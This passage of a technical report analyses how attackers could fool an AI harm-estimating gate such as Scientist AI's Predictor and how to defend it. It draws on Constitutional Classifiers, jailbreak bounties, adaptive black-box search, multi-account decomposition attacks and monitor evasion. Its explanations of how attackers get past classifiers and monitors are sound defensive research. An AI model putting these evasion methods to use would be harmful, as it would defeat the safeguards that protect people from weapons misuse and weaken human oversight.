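Outside toy settings, nobody can evaluate the theories exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect a trained network to do it, and an attacker could then lower all the estimates at once by finding an input that the network misreads. Write ℓᵢ for the correct log-odds of harm under theory *i*, *e* for an error that affects every theory's estimate, and *e*ᵢ for the error specific to theory *i*. The guardrail then reports

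$$\max_i\,(\ell_i + e + e_i) = e + \max_i\,(\ell_i + e_i)$$

Taking the maximum protects against errors specific to one theory, because an attacker who lowers that theory's estimate leaves the others unchanged. It doesn't protect against an error that all the theories share. If a disguised wording makes the network underestimate harm by 2 in log-odds under every theory, the 30% in the earlier example becomes 5.5% and the action passes.

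The same problem affects any group of checks. Suppose that three checks each miss 5% of harmful inputs. If their errors are independent, all three miss an input with probability

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 0.0125%. Now suppose that a shared flaw lets 2% of harmful inputs past all three. Each check still misses 5% overall, so a test of each one separately would look exactly the same. But the three together miss at least 2%, which is 160 times as many, and adding ten more checks with the same flaw wouldn't lower that figure.

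The difference grows when an attacker can retry. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 0.0125% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.2%. If each has a 2% chance, it is about 87%.

Combining checks also adds false alarms. If each of the three checks stops 2% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent, a gate that blocks anything stopped by at least one check will block 5.9% of harmless inputs. It will block fewer if the errors overlap, so the checks that protect best against an attacker also tend to cause the most false alarms.

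An attacker can also target the search for an alarming theory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior, and they suggest sampling candidates with a trained network. If an attacker's text keeps the network from proposing the alarming theory, the guardrail never evaluates that theory.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with varied and partly independent controls. The shared-error example shows why the controls' independence matters more than their number. Ten theories evaluated by one network may protect less than two systems built by different teams from different data.

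### Attacks on Bayesian neural networks

Researchers have tested a related idea on image classifiers. An ordinary neural network has one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over many possible sets and averages their predictions. If different sets of weights lead to different mistakes, averaging should cancel some of them. Disagreement among the predictions could also warn that an image has been attacked.

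In 2020, Carbone and colleagues argued that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks that follow the *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the error. In theory, with unlimited data, this gradient vanishes for images like those in the training set. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also cites experiments in which these networks withstood attacks that don't use the gradient. In other experiments, attacked images tended to produce high uncertainty.

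Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accepted the theory about unlimited data but rejected the conclusion that real Bayesian networks are inherently robust. They found implementation errors in the code behind several earlier results, and the evidence of robustness disappeared once they fixed them. One pitfall they describe is averaging the gradients of the individual networks instead of attacking the network's average prediction. This usually gives a weaker attack, which makes the defence look better than it is.

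They then trained their own networks with four methods, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Fairly simple attacks broke all of them. The warning from disagreement also failed, even though the attacks were designed only to cause a wrong answer, not to hide the uncertainty. In another test, the networks were supposed to reject unfamiliar kinds of image, but the attacks made them reject familiar ones instead. An attacker could do the same to a harm estimator to fill the review queue.

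Given enough time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the four methods, samples from the exact posterior over the weights, but it is practical only for networks of up to a few hundred thousand weights. The networks trained with it were probably much closer to their posterior than a large Predictor would be to its own, and the attacks still worked. A likely reason is that all the sampled networks have the same architecture and learned from the same images, so they share errors. Bengio hopes that more computing power will make harm estimators safer by bringing them closer to the true posterior. If this explanation is right, doing so won't remove errors that every plausible theory shares.

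The comparison is limited because Scientist AI would average over theories of the world, which could differ from one another far more than the weight settings of a single image classifier do. Attackers also can't change text by tiny amounts, as they can with pixels. The results remove the main experimental support for expecting Bayesian averaging to protect a harm estimator, but they don't show that a Bayesian estimator would be easy to fool.

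Some protection can be proved. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to calculate bounds on a Bayesian network's behavior over a whole set of inputs. The bounds apply to two kinds of robustness. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives acceptable outputs for every input in the set. *Decision robustness* means that the system's final decision is acceptable for every input in the set, which is the property a gate's operator needs. The method has worked on traffic signs and aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can specify the set of inputs precisely, but nobody has a comparable description of all the ways to phrase a harmful request.

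### Text stored as "someone claimed x"

An ordinary language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's web page as the same kind of text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in the page. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose training the Predictor only on records labeled as *factual observations* or *communication acts*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time, and most text gets this label. LawZero describes this as the distinction between "X is true" and "someone claimed X is true".

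The paper's example is a statement by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record requires the Predictor to accept only that the society wrote this. The claim that the Earth accelerates upward is separate, and the Predictor should give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with nearly all the other data.

The same applies to embedded instructions. If an email tells the reader to disregard earlier instructions, the record includes the fact that the sender wrote those words. The Predictor need not follow them, and it can count them as evidence that the sender is acting in bad faith. This should block attacks that work only because a model follows instructions, and keep the Predictor from accepting unsupported claims as true.

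False evidence remains a problem because an accurate record can contain a lie. An estimator that labels a statement as a claim must still decide how much weight to give it. In the pharmacy example, the estimator already treated the job as only a claim, and its estimate still fell to 4%.

Planted training data raises the same difficulty. A false record is evidence only that some source made a statement, and the statement's truth is one of several possible explanations, so a single record does little damage. But if each apparently independent source triples the odds that a claim is true, ten sources multiply the odds by 59,049. If one person wrote all ten, the multiplier should be closer to 3, and the Predictor has to infer that the sources have a common origin to get this right.

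An attacker can also target the *contextualizer*, the component that assigns the labels. If it wrongly labels the pharmacy claim as a verified fact, the Predictor will rule out the 20 liars among the 500 people who made it, and the estimate will fall from 4% to nearly zero. Tool results look like a weak spot because a program's output counts as a factual observation. When the program has fetched a web page, the only fact is that the page contained certain words, and a contextualizer that ignores this difference would label a stranger's claims as facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what the contextualizer must do but give no algorithm for it. If it is itself a neural network, attackers can search for its errors too.

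The labelling also doesn't prevent Predictor errors unrelated to obedience, such as those that commands caused in the two similarity models.

Bengio and colleagues claim only partial robustness for these reasons, and they say that attacks on the contextualizer and the training data remain a danger. The protection would also be weaker in a harm estimator adapted from an existing language model, because labels added later may not undo what the model learned from unlabelled text.

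### Reasoning in scored steps

The Predictor can estimate harm directly or, more slowly, through the Explainer. The Explainer generates a few relevant statements, such as "the user works in a pharmacy" or "the answer is precise enough to follow". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, uses those probabilities to draw true-or-false values, and estimates harm given those values. The system repeats this with several sets of statements and averages the harm estimates.

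Bengio and colleagues argue that a falsely low estimate is harder to sustain in this mode, because training penalises statements that are inconsistent with one another. But their argument is about a hidden goal inside the Predictor. The penalty applies during training, whereas an outside attacker needs only one query on which the finished network is consistent but wrong.

Whether the intermediate steps hinder the attacker depends on how they combine. Suppose the Predictor finds five separate ways an answer could cause harm, each contributing 2 percentage points to a total of 10%, and the limit is 5%. Hiding one lowers the total only to 8%, so an attacker has to hide three to get below the limit. A direct estimate might have missed some of the five, so here the slower mode gives the attacker more to hide.

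Now suppose that harm requires three things to happen in sequence: the user intends harm, the answer works, and nobody intervenes. If each has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, the estimate is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

Lowering any one of the three step probabilities to 0.19 brings the estimate down to 4.75%, which passes. That requires a shift of 1.45 in log-odds, compared with 1.05 to lower a direct estimate by the same amount. But a chain of steps gives the attacker more targets. The attacker can shift whichever step is easiest to influence, or shift all three by only 0.57 each.

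The Explainer can also leave out the crucial statement. If it includes that statement in 10% of its samples and the system averages over five samples, all five will omit it 59% of the time, even without an attack. An attacker could resubmit the request until that happens, or supply a harmless explanation that makes the crucial statement less likely to appear.

An operator could benefit from running both modes and sending large disagreements to a reviewer, because an attacker would then have to lower both estimates together. The written steps would also help the reviewer, who might notice that the whole estimate depends on an unverified job title. But the same Predictor scores every statement, so an input that leads it to score statements wrongly may lower both estimates without triggering a review.

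### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns what training produces. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm above a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

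*R*_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. It is the highest share of them in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with similar training error. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a group. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the conclusion depends on arguments that both are small.

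The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

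An attacker can exploit a Predictor's errors even when they have no pattern. Suppose the Predictor underestimates the harm in a random 1% of wordings. It would almost never make this error on all 10,000 turns by chance, but someone who controls the chatbot's proposals can reword each turn until it passes. That takes 100 tries per turn on average, or about a million tries in total.

One could try to extend the theorem by counting as dangerous any Predictor that an attacker could exploit. The inequality might still hold, but *R*_shell would probably no longer be small, because exploitable errors are common in neural networks. The paper proposes adversarial searches to challenge the theorem's premises, but those searches look for dangerous Predictors among many training runs, not for queries that fool one particular Predictor.

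The paper's accuracy claims have a similar gap. They depend on the assumption that, with enough training, the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor is far from the posterior approaches zero. This share depends on which queries people send, and the assumption keeps that mix fixed during training. But an attacker chooses queries after training, by looking for ones the Predictor still gets wrong.

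## Protect the gate in deployment

Better training won't remove every error an attacker could find, so the operator also has to protect the gate once it is in service. The best-documented example of such protection is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of their methods would be easier to apply to a harm estimator than others.

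### Training from written rules

The 2025 version starts from a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language about allowed and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with acquiring restricted ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turned such rules into training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
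2. Software translates and rewords these examples or recasts them in the style of known attacks, keeping the original labels.
3. A language model generates further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless text to keep false alarms down.

They train two classifiers on this data. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the answer classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if its score exceeds a threshold.

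These labels wouldn't work for a harm estimator, because they record which category a text belongs to, not whether anyone came to harm after reading it. Training on them would produce another misuse classifier. The rewording step is more useful. Translating a request barely changes the posterior, so developers could train the network to give the original and the translation nearly the same estimate. They shouldn't do this with encoded requests, because the choice to encode a request can be evidence about the sender.

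A harm estimator could also check an answer while the model writes it, but every check would require new calls to the Predictor. Checking once per paragraph would require fewer calls, though the system would have to hold each paragraph back until the check finished.

### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. But the guarded prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

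An improved version cut the success rate of machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demonstration that February, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question held over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

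The demonstration was easier to beat than a live service. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In real use, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and retrain the classifiers against the attacks it finds.

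One apparent universal jailbreak in the earlier bounty programme came from a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. The code around a harm estimator also needs testing. The Scientist AI scaffold, for instance, should withhold the answer if any call to the Predictor fails.

### Reading the question and answer together

An attacker can evade separate classifiers for requests and answers by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. But disguises make the answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

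They replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer in the context of the request. To compare systems, they counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier cut the number found per query by more than half, but it needed 50% more computation because a larger model now processed the answers.

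The results for all four systems they tested were:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

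The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If the finds were independent, they would find two or fewer by chance about 21% of the time. The corresponding figure for the last row is 12%.

Developers could easily add this measure to a harm estimator that guards a chatbot, and probably should, because the estimator would no longer have to predict what the chatbot will write.

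### A cheap first stage

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It reads every exchange and escalates about 10% of them to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. Since the small classifier costs about a third as much to run, the expected cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

of what it would cost to run the large classifier on everything. The measured saving over the original exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, because the team also used newer models and more efficient software.

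Escalating a harmless request uses some computation but doesn't annoy the user, so the first stage can use a much lower threshold for flagging requests than a gate that refuses on its own. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second blocks 95% of those, the gate stops 93%. Adding the first stage saves money and reduces false alarms, but it can't stop attacks that the large classifier would have missed.

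The same arrangement could make a slow harm estimator practical, with a misuse classifier screening the traffic and the estimator judging only the cases the classifier escalates. The operator would need to recalibrate the estimator on those cases, since screening can make it miscalibrated. More seriously, the classifier may pass unfamiliar kinds of dangerous requests, for which an estimator that predicts consequences should be most useful. Sending the estimator a random sample of the traffic the classifier passes would reveal some of these misses but would not prevent most of them.

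### Adding a probe

The final system's first stage, a *linear probe*, needs even less computation. As a language model processes text, it computes many internal numbers called *activations*. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no work. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

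The training labels cover whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the passages that the probe scored as most suspicious. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger it.

The probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The system then combines the two scores, both in log-odds:

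$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe's score is 2, the classifier's is 3, and the threshold is 0. The combined score is 2.45, so the system refuses. If the attacker finds wording that lowers the classifier's score by 5, to −2, the classifier alone would allow the request. The combined score falls only to 0.20, so the system still refuses. The attacker could also try to keep the probe's score too low to trigger escalation. If that worked, the exchange would never reach the classifier.

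The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This is useful because, as the shared-error example showed, extra checks add little if they all make the same mistakes. Anthropic also argues that a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but the separate tests of the probe used recorded attacks, which couldn't adapt to it.

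An operator could combine a harm estimator with a probe on the chatbot or agent it guards. A probe on the Predictor would be less independent, because an input that causes the Predictor to err may also distort its activations. A weighted average of the estimate and the probe's score would no longer estimate the probability of harm. It would be simpler to keep the estimate unchanged and send a case to a reviewer when the probe flags it.

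### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak had to get the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, as scored by an automatic grader. An attack that did this for only seven questions would count as a high-risk vulnerability.

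The result also depends on who tests the system. In the two-stage system without the probe, participants in the bounty programme found no single attack that made the system match an unguarded model on every question. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long *shadow deployment* on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system's verdicts are normally recorded but not acted on. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the previous generation.

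The 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the model, so this kind of protection no longer needs to add much.

### Making attempts expensive

An attacker who can keep trying may beat even a strong classifier. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated search beat the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, using about 660,000 queries that cost $330. The search received only pass-or-block verdicts, so hiding the classifiers' scores was not enough to stop it. But it triggered many blocks, and it ran on accounts that Anthropic had exempted from bans.

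Bans could make the attack much more expensive. If half of the 660,000 queries were blocked and the operator closed each account after 20 blocks, the attacker would need 16,500 accounts. At $1 each, they would cost $16,500, fifty times as much as the queries.

A search against a weaker gate takes much less time. The October 2026 search by Li and colleagues took about 200 seconds and cost about $0.05 against Jev, and took about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra. It succeeded five times on Jev and eleven times on GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. That is an average of about 40 seconds per success on Jev and 145 on GPT-6 Astra.

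Most of the difference in time comes from how long each system takes to answer. Jev's median was 0.7 seconds, while the LLM judges took 4 to 24 seconds. A slow gate is a poor defence, because an attacker can run many searches at once while an honest user has to wait. For an AI agent that takes 100 actions in a row, checking each one would add 70 seconds with Jev and nearly eight minutes with GPT-6 Astra. To avoid that delay, an operator might check only some of the actions.

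A better approach is to use a fast gate and limit attempts. If each account is limited to 20 blocked requests a day, it can run only two or three failed eight-query searches a day, however fast the gate is. The limit should count blocks rather than all requests, so that it rarely affects ordinary users. A toxicologist might still reach it, but the operator could raise her limit after checking who she is.

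Limits on attempts don't depend on how the gate works, so they suit a harm estimator equally well. For an agent, the limit applies to how many candidate actions it may submit, including reworded versions of rejected ones. As in the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 candidates, submitting fewer makes it less likely that one passes because the estimator underestimated its harm.

### Monitoring across requests

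Counting blocks per account doesn't stop an attacker who uses many accounts. Davies and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across batches of queries, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in real time. It works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds it to a group of similar requests, whichever accounts they came from.
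3. If the request is suspicious enough, or enough suspicion has built up in the group, the system collects the most suspicious related conversations.
4. A language model reads those conversations together and decides whether the new request is part of an attack.

In simulated traffic, the monitor caught cyberattacks split across accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that checked one conversation at a time. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers had reused variants of the same attack on several accounts. This kind of monitor should be well suited to detecting adaptive searches, since they produce many such variants.

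Weak signals can add up quickly. Suppose a group of requests starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as honest users to send each near-copy. Ten independent near-copies would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about 9%. But thirty students with the same chemistry homework could also send near-copies, and treating each one as independent evidence would make the class look like a coordinated attack. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and they used at most 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a much lower ratio than real services have.

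Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify a more basic limit in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless-looking part of a dangerous project. The log looks the same whether one attacker controls all three or three strangers do, so the operator cannot determine from the log which it is.

If honest and malicious requests for these parts look alike, an operator who refuses 1% of the honest ones will refuse only 1% of the attacker's. The attacker then has a 97% chance (0.99³) of getting all three parts on the first try, and can retry if one is refused.

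Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, mixed with honest requests for the same parts of those tasks. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task that the monitors hadn't seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

Brown and colleagues' monitor worked because the parts of an attack shared something that ordinary traffic lacked. Sun and colleagues removed that advantage by including honest users who wanted the same things as the attackers. *TwinGate* (2026) reports good results with a monitor that needs no account information, but when Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version under their conditions, no policy met both requirements.

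A harm estimator could use other requests more directly than a classifier can, because the context in the Scientist AI rule can include earlier queries. It might detect a dangerous combination that no rule had anticipated. But it would have only the same log, so even an exact posterior couldn't reveal which strangers are sharing answers with each other. The operator needs information from outside the log, such as verified identities, or has to make new accounts hard to get. If most honest users have long-standing accounts, the operator can restrict sensitive answers for new accounts without affecting many people. These measures reduce privacy and deny access to some people who have good reasons to ask but can't or won't prove who they are.

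### Delayed and batched answers

If the operator releases verdicts on sensitive requests once a day, an adaptive search with eight successive steps takes eight days instead of a few seconds. An attacker can still send hundreds of variants each day, so the operator also has to limit the number of attempts.

Waiting also lets a monitor compare the whole batch of requests before any answer goes out. A near-copy sent at noon could then count against a request sent at nine, whose answer a real-time monitor would already have released. Sun and colleagues list delayed verification among the measures that could get around the limit they identified, if it adds new information about the user or how the answer will be used.

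A harm estimator could use delays in the same way, and its slower mode of reasoning might require them anyway. Delays would suit a request for a detailed laboratory protocol, which can usually wait a day, but would be dangerous for someone who has just inhaled fumes from mixed cleaning products.

### False alarms as the price of strictness

Jev is fast, but it flagged 27% of the harmless requests in the October 2026 comparison, while the LLM judges flagged 9% to 17%. With only 100 requests per system, the difference is clear only between Jev and GLM-5.2, which had the fewest false alarms. The harmless test requests resembled harmful ones, so these rates aren't comparable with the 0.05% for Anthropic's classifiers on everyday traffic. If harmless requests like these make up 1% of a service's million daily requests, Jev would stop 2,700 of them a day and GLM-5.2 would stop 900.

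Li and colleagues suspect that the same strictness makes Jev both hard to manipulate and likely to block borderline requests. Its resistance may also be fragile. When they added only a request for a general explanation, Jev's average severity grade fell from 2.53 to 2.23, close to the blocking threshold of 2. An operator who raised that threshold slightly to reduce false alarms could lose much of the protection.

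Checking Jev's verdicts with a second model has a similar trade-off. Suppose an operator sends everything Jev stops to GLM-5.2 and blocks only what both would stop. If their errors were independent, the share of harmless requests blocked would fall from 27% to 2.4%, but the share of harmful requests caught would fall from 79% to 64%. If their errors overlapped completely, the gate would block 9% of harmless requests and still catch 79% of harmful ones. Li and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which an LLM rechecks Jev's uncertain verdicts on low-severity requests, but they haven't tested it.

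Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On everyday multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate. The operator of a harm estimator could choose α in the same way, allowing more false alarms for catastrophic harms than for minor ones.

| Measure | What it protects against | Cost | Tested on |
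|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reworded and disguised examples | Disguised wording | Generating and checking the data | Classifier |
| Reading the question and answer together | Answers that look harmless out of context | 50% more computation than separate classifiers | Classifier |
| A cheap first stage | High computing costs and some false alarms, not missed attacks | The second stage never sees what the first misses | Classifier |
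| A probe combined with an external classifier | Inputs that fool only one of them | Little computation, but needs access to the model's activations | Classifier |
| A stricter threshold | Attacks that shift the score only slightly | More refusals, up to 44% of traffic in Anthropic's prototype | Classifier |
| Limits on blocked attempts, and bans | Adaptive search from a few accounts | Locks out some honest users with borderline requests | Neither |
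| Identity checks or a charge for new accounts | Search or split requests from many accounts | Less privacy and access | Neither |
| Monitoring across requests | Repeated variants, and split requests that have something in common | Delay for about 1% of traffic; weaker when honest requests look the same | Classifier |
| Delayed or batched answers | Search that depends on quick feedback | Slow service, unsuitable for emergencies | Neither |
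| A second opinion on uncertain blocks | False alarms | Another chance for an attack to pass | Neither |

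## Test the gate against attackers who adapt

Nobody has reported testing these protections on a harm estimator, so an operator who builds one will have to measure how well they work. The measurement can go wrong in both directions. Random changes of verdict can make a sound gate look weak, and a feeble search can make a weak gate look sound. This procedure guards against both:

1. Write down the harm, the threshold, the gate's version, what the attacker can see and how many queries the attacker gets.
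2. Measure how many harmful and harmless inputs the gate stops without any attack.
3. Send the same inputs again and count how often the verdict changes.
4. Run a fixed set of known attacks.
5. Run adaptive searches in two arms, one that sees scores and one that sees only verdicts, with the same number of queries.
6. Repeat each successful attack with fresh queries.
7. Record what the protected model answers, or what the agent does, after each pass.

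### Before the first attack

Testers who define success after seeing the results can pick whichever definition looks best. The written plan should also say when the test stops. Suppose a gate fails on 1% of attacks and the testers want a run of 300 attacks without a failure. Their first attempt has a 4.9% chance of success. If they patch each input that fails and restart the count, they will get a clean run after about 20 attempts on average, even if the patches do nothing for other inputs. Testers who want the option to stop early can use confidence bounds that account for early stopping, like those in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026).

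The plan should name the gate's version because a vendor may update the model during testing. Wu and Lim counted any reply from a different version of Jev as a failed call.

The attack success rate covers only inputs the gate originally stopped, so interpreting it requires the baseline catch rate without an attack. In the phishing test, for instance, forged approvals succeeded 29% of the time against Jev, which reduced its catch from 62 emails in 100 to about 44. The GLM judges still caught between 68 and 75.

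The baseline should also include harmless inputs, because a gate that blocks everything would stop every attack. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard missed only 7% of the attacks in one dataset but also blocked 86% of the harmless inputs.

Repeating unaltered inputs shows how much of an apparent attack effect is chance. Li and colleagues sent 200 moderation requests to each system two more times. Jev's verdict changed in 1.0% of the 400 comparisons, and the LLM judges' verdicts changed in 4.8% to 8.6%. On emails, Jev's verdict never changed, and the judges' verdicts changed 1.5% to 5.2% of the time. A 5% attack success rate is therefore meaningful evidence that the attack affects Jev, but very weak evidence that it affects a judge that changes 8% of its verdicts on unaltered inputs.

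These percentages count every change of verdict, including changes from block to review and changes on harmless requests. It is fairer to compare an attack success rate with the share of stopped harmful inputs that pass when sent again unchanged. Suppose a gate always stops 80 harmful requests and stops another ten half the time. With no attack, it stops about 85 of the 90 on the first run, and two or three of those 85 pass on the second. An attack that does nothing would therefore appear to succeed about 3% of the time.

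Making several clean calls per input reduces this problem. In two of their experiments, Wu and Lim kept a case only if Jev chose a safe action in at least three of five clean calls. They also interleaved the clean and attacked calls so a temporary change in the service would affect both alike.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Fixed attacks take little effort to run, and testers can send identical text to several gates. They can also catch known weaknesses that a search would miss if it started in the wrong place. Testers should check that every text reached the gate, since safety filters elsewhere in the system can remove the test inputs.

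A good result at this stage is weak evidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 well-known defences, mostly with success rates above 90%. The papers that introduced those defences had reported rates near zero.

Both arms of the adaptive search should use the same requests, starting material and number of queries. Otherwise, an advantage from extra queries could look like an advantage from seeing scores. Testers should also report success after each number of queries, not just at the end. Jawad and colleagues tested gates made from a general-purpose language model with written instructions. A gate whose instructions an optimiser had chosen for average performance missed 37% of attacks in the ordinary test and 80% when the attacker had 40 tries at each attack. Another gate, with instructions chosen to keep misses below 10%, missed at most 7% even after 100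 tries.

Adaptive searches take more compute than fixed attacks, so testers may run them on only some of the cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive results for 40 cases selected as vulnerable. A success rate from such a sample can show that a defence can fail, but it will overstate how often it fails on typical cases.

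Successful attacks need to be retested with fresh queries because a search makes many attempts, and some can succeed by chance. Suppose a gate stops a certain request 95% of the time, regardless of wording. In a search with eight queries, at least one will still pass 34% of the time, so a test with 50 such requests would produce about 17 false successes. Wu and Lim therefore repeated each attack they had selected five times and counted a success only if at least three of the new calls chose the attacker's action. In the example, a request would meet that standard by chance about once in 900 tests. The confirmation took 10,200 calls, compared with 12,750 for the search.

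A single pass still matters if the attacker can resubmit a request until it gets through. In that case, a 5% pass rate is a weakness, even though the attack wording didn't cause it. Testers should report single passes separately from confirmed successes.

Recording the answers prevents another kind of overcount. Suppose 100 altered requests pass the gate, and the chatbot refuses 60, explains people's motives in 30 cases and gives a dangerous method in 10. The gate's error rate depends on which of these answers would cause harm. An agent's bad choice may also cause no harm, since some of the attacker's tools in Wu and Lim's test can do damage only after other actions.

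For the Scientist AI rule, testers should also log the release estimate and the abstention estimate separately. An attacker could pass the gate by lowering the first or raising the second, and the two errors need different repairs.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a gate withstands 300 independent attacks. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result satisfies

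$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01$$

A failure rate of 1% may sound low, but an attacker with 500 independent tries would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

A test therefore has to be much larger than the attack it is meant to rule out:

| Attacks withstood | Failure rate still possible | Chance of a success in 500 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
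| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 5% |

The attacker's chance can be this high even if the tries aren't independent. *TRACE* (2026) derives a lower bound of the same form for long conversations, assuming only that the chance of a failure at each turn, if none has happened yet, is at least *p*.

Even that assumption can be wrong. A 1% failure rate might mean that one request in 100 always passes and the other 99 never do, so repeating a typical request 500 times would gain nothing. The instructions that missed at most 7% of attacks after 100 tries had missed 2% in the ordinary test. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, 87% of attacks would have succeeded within 100 tries, so the errors were probably concentrated in a few inputs.

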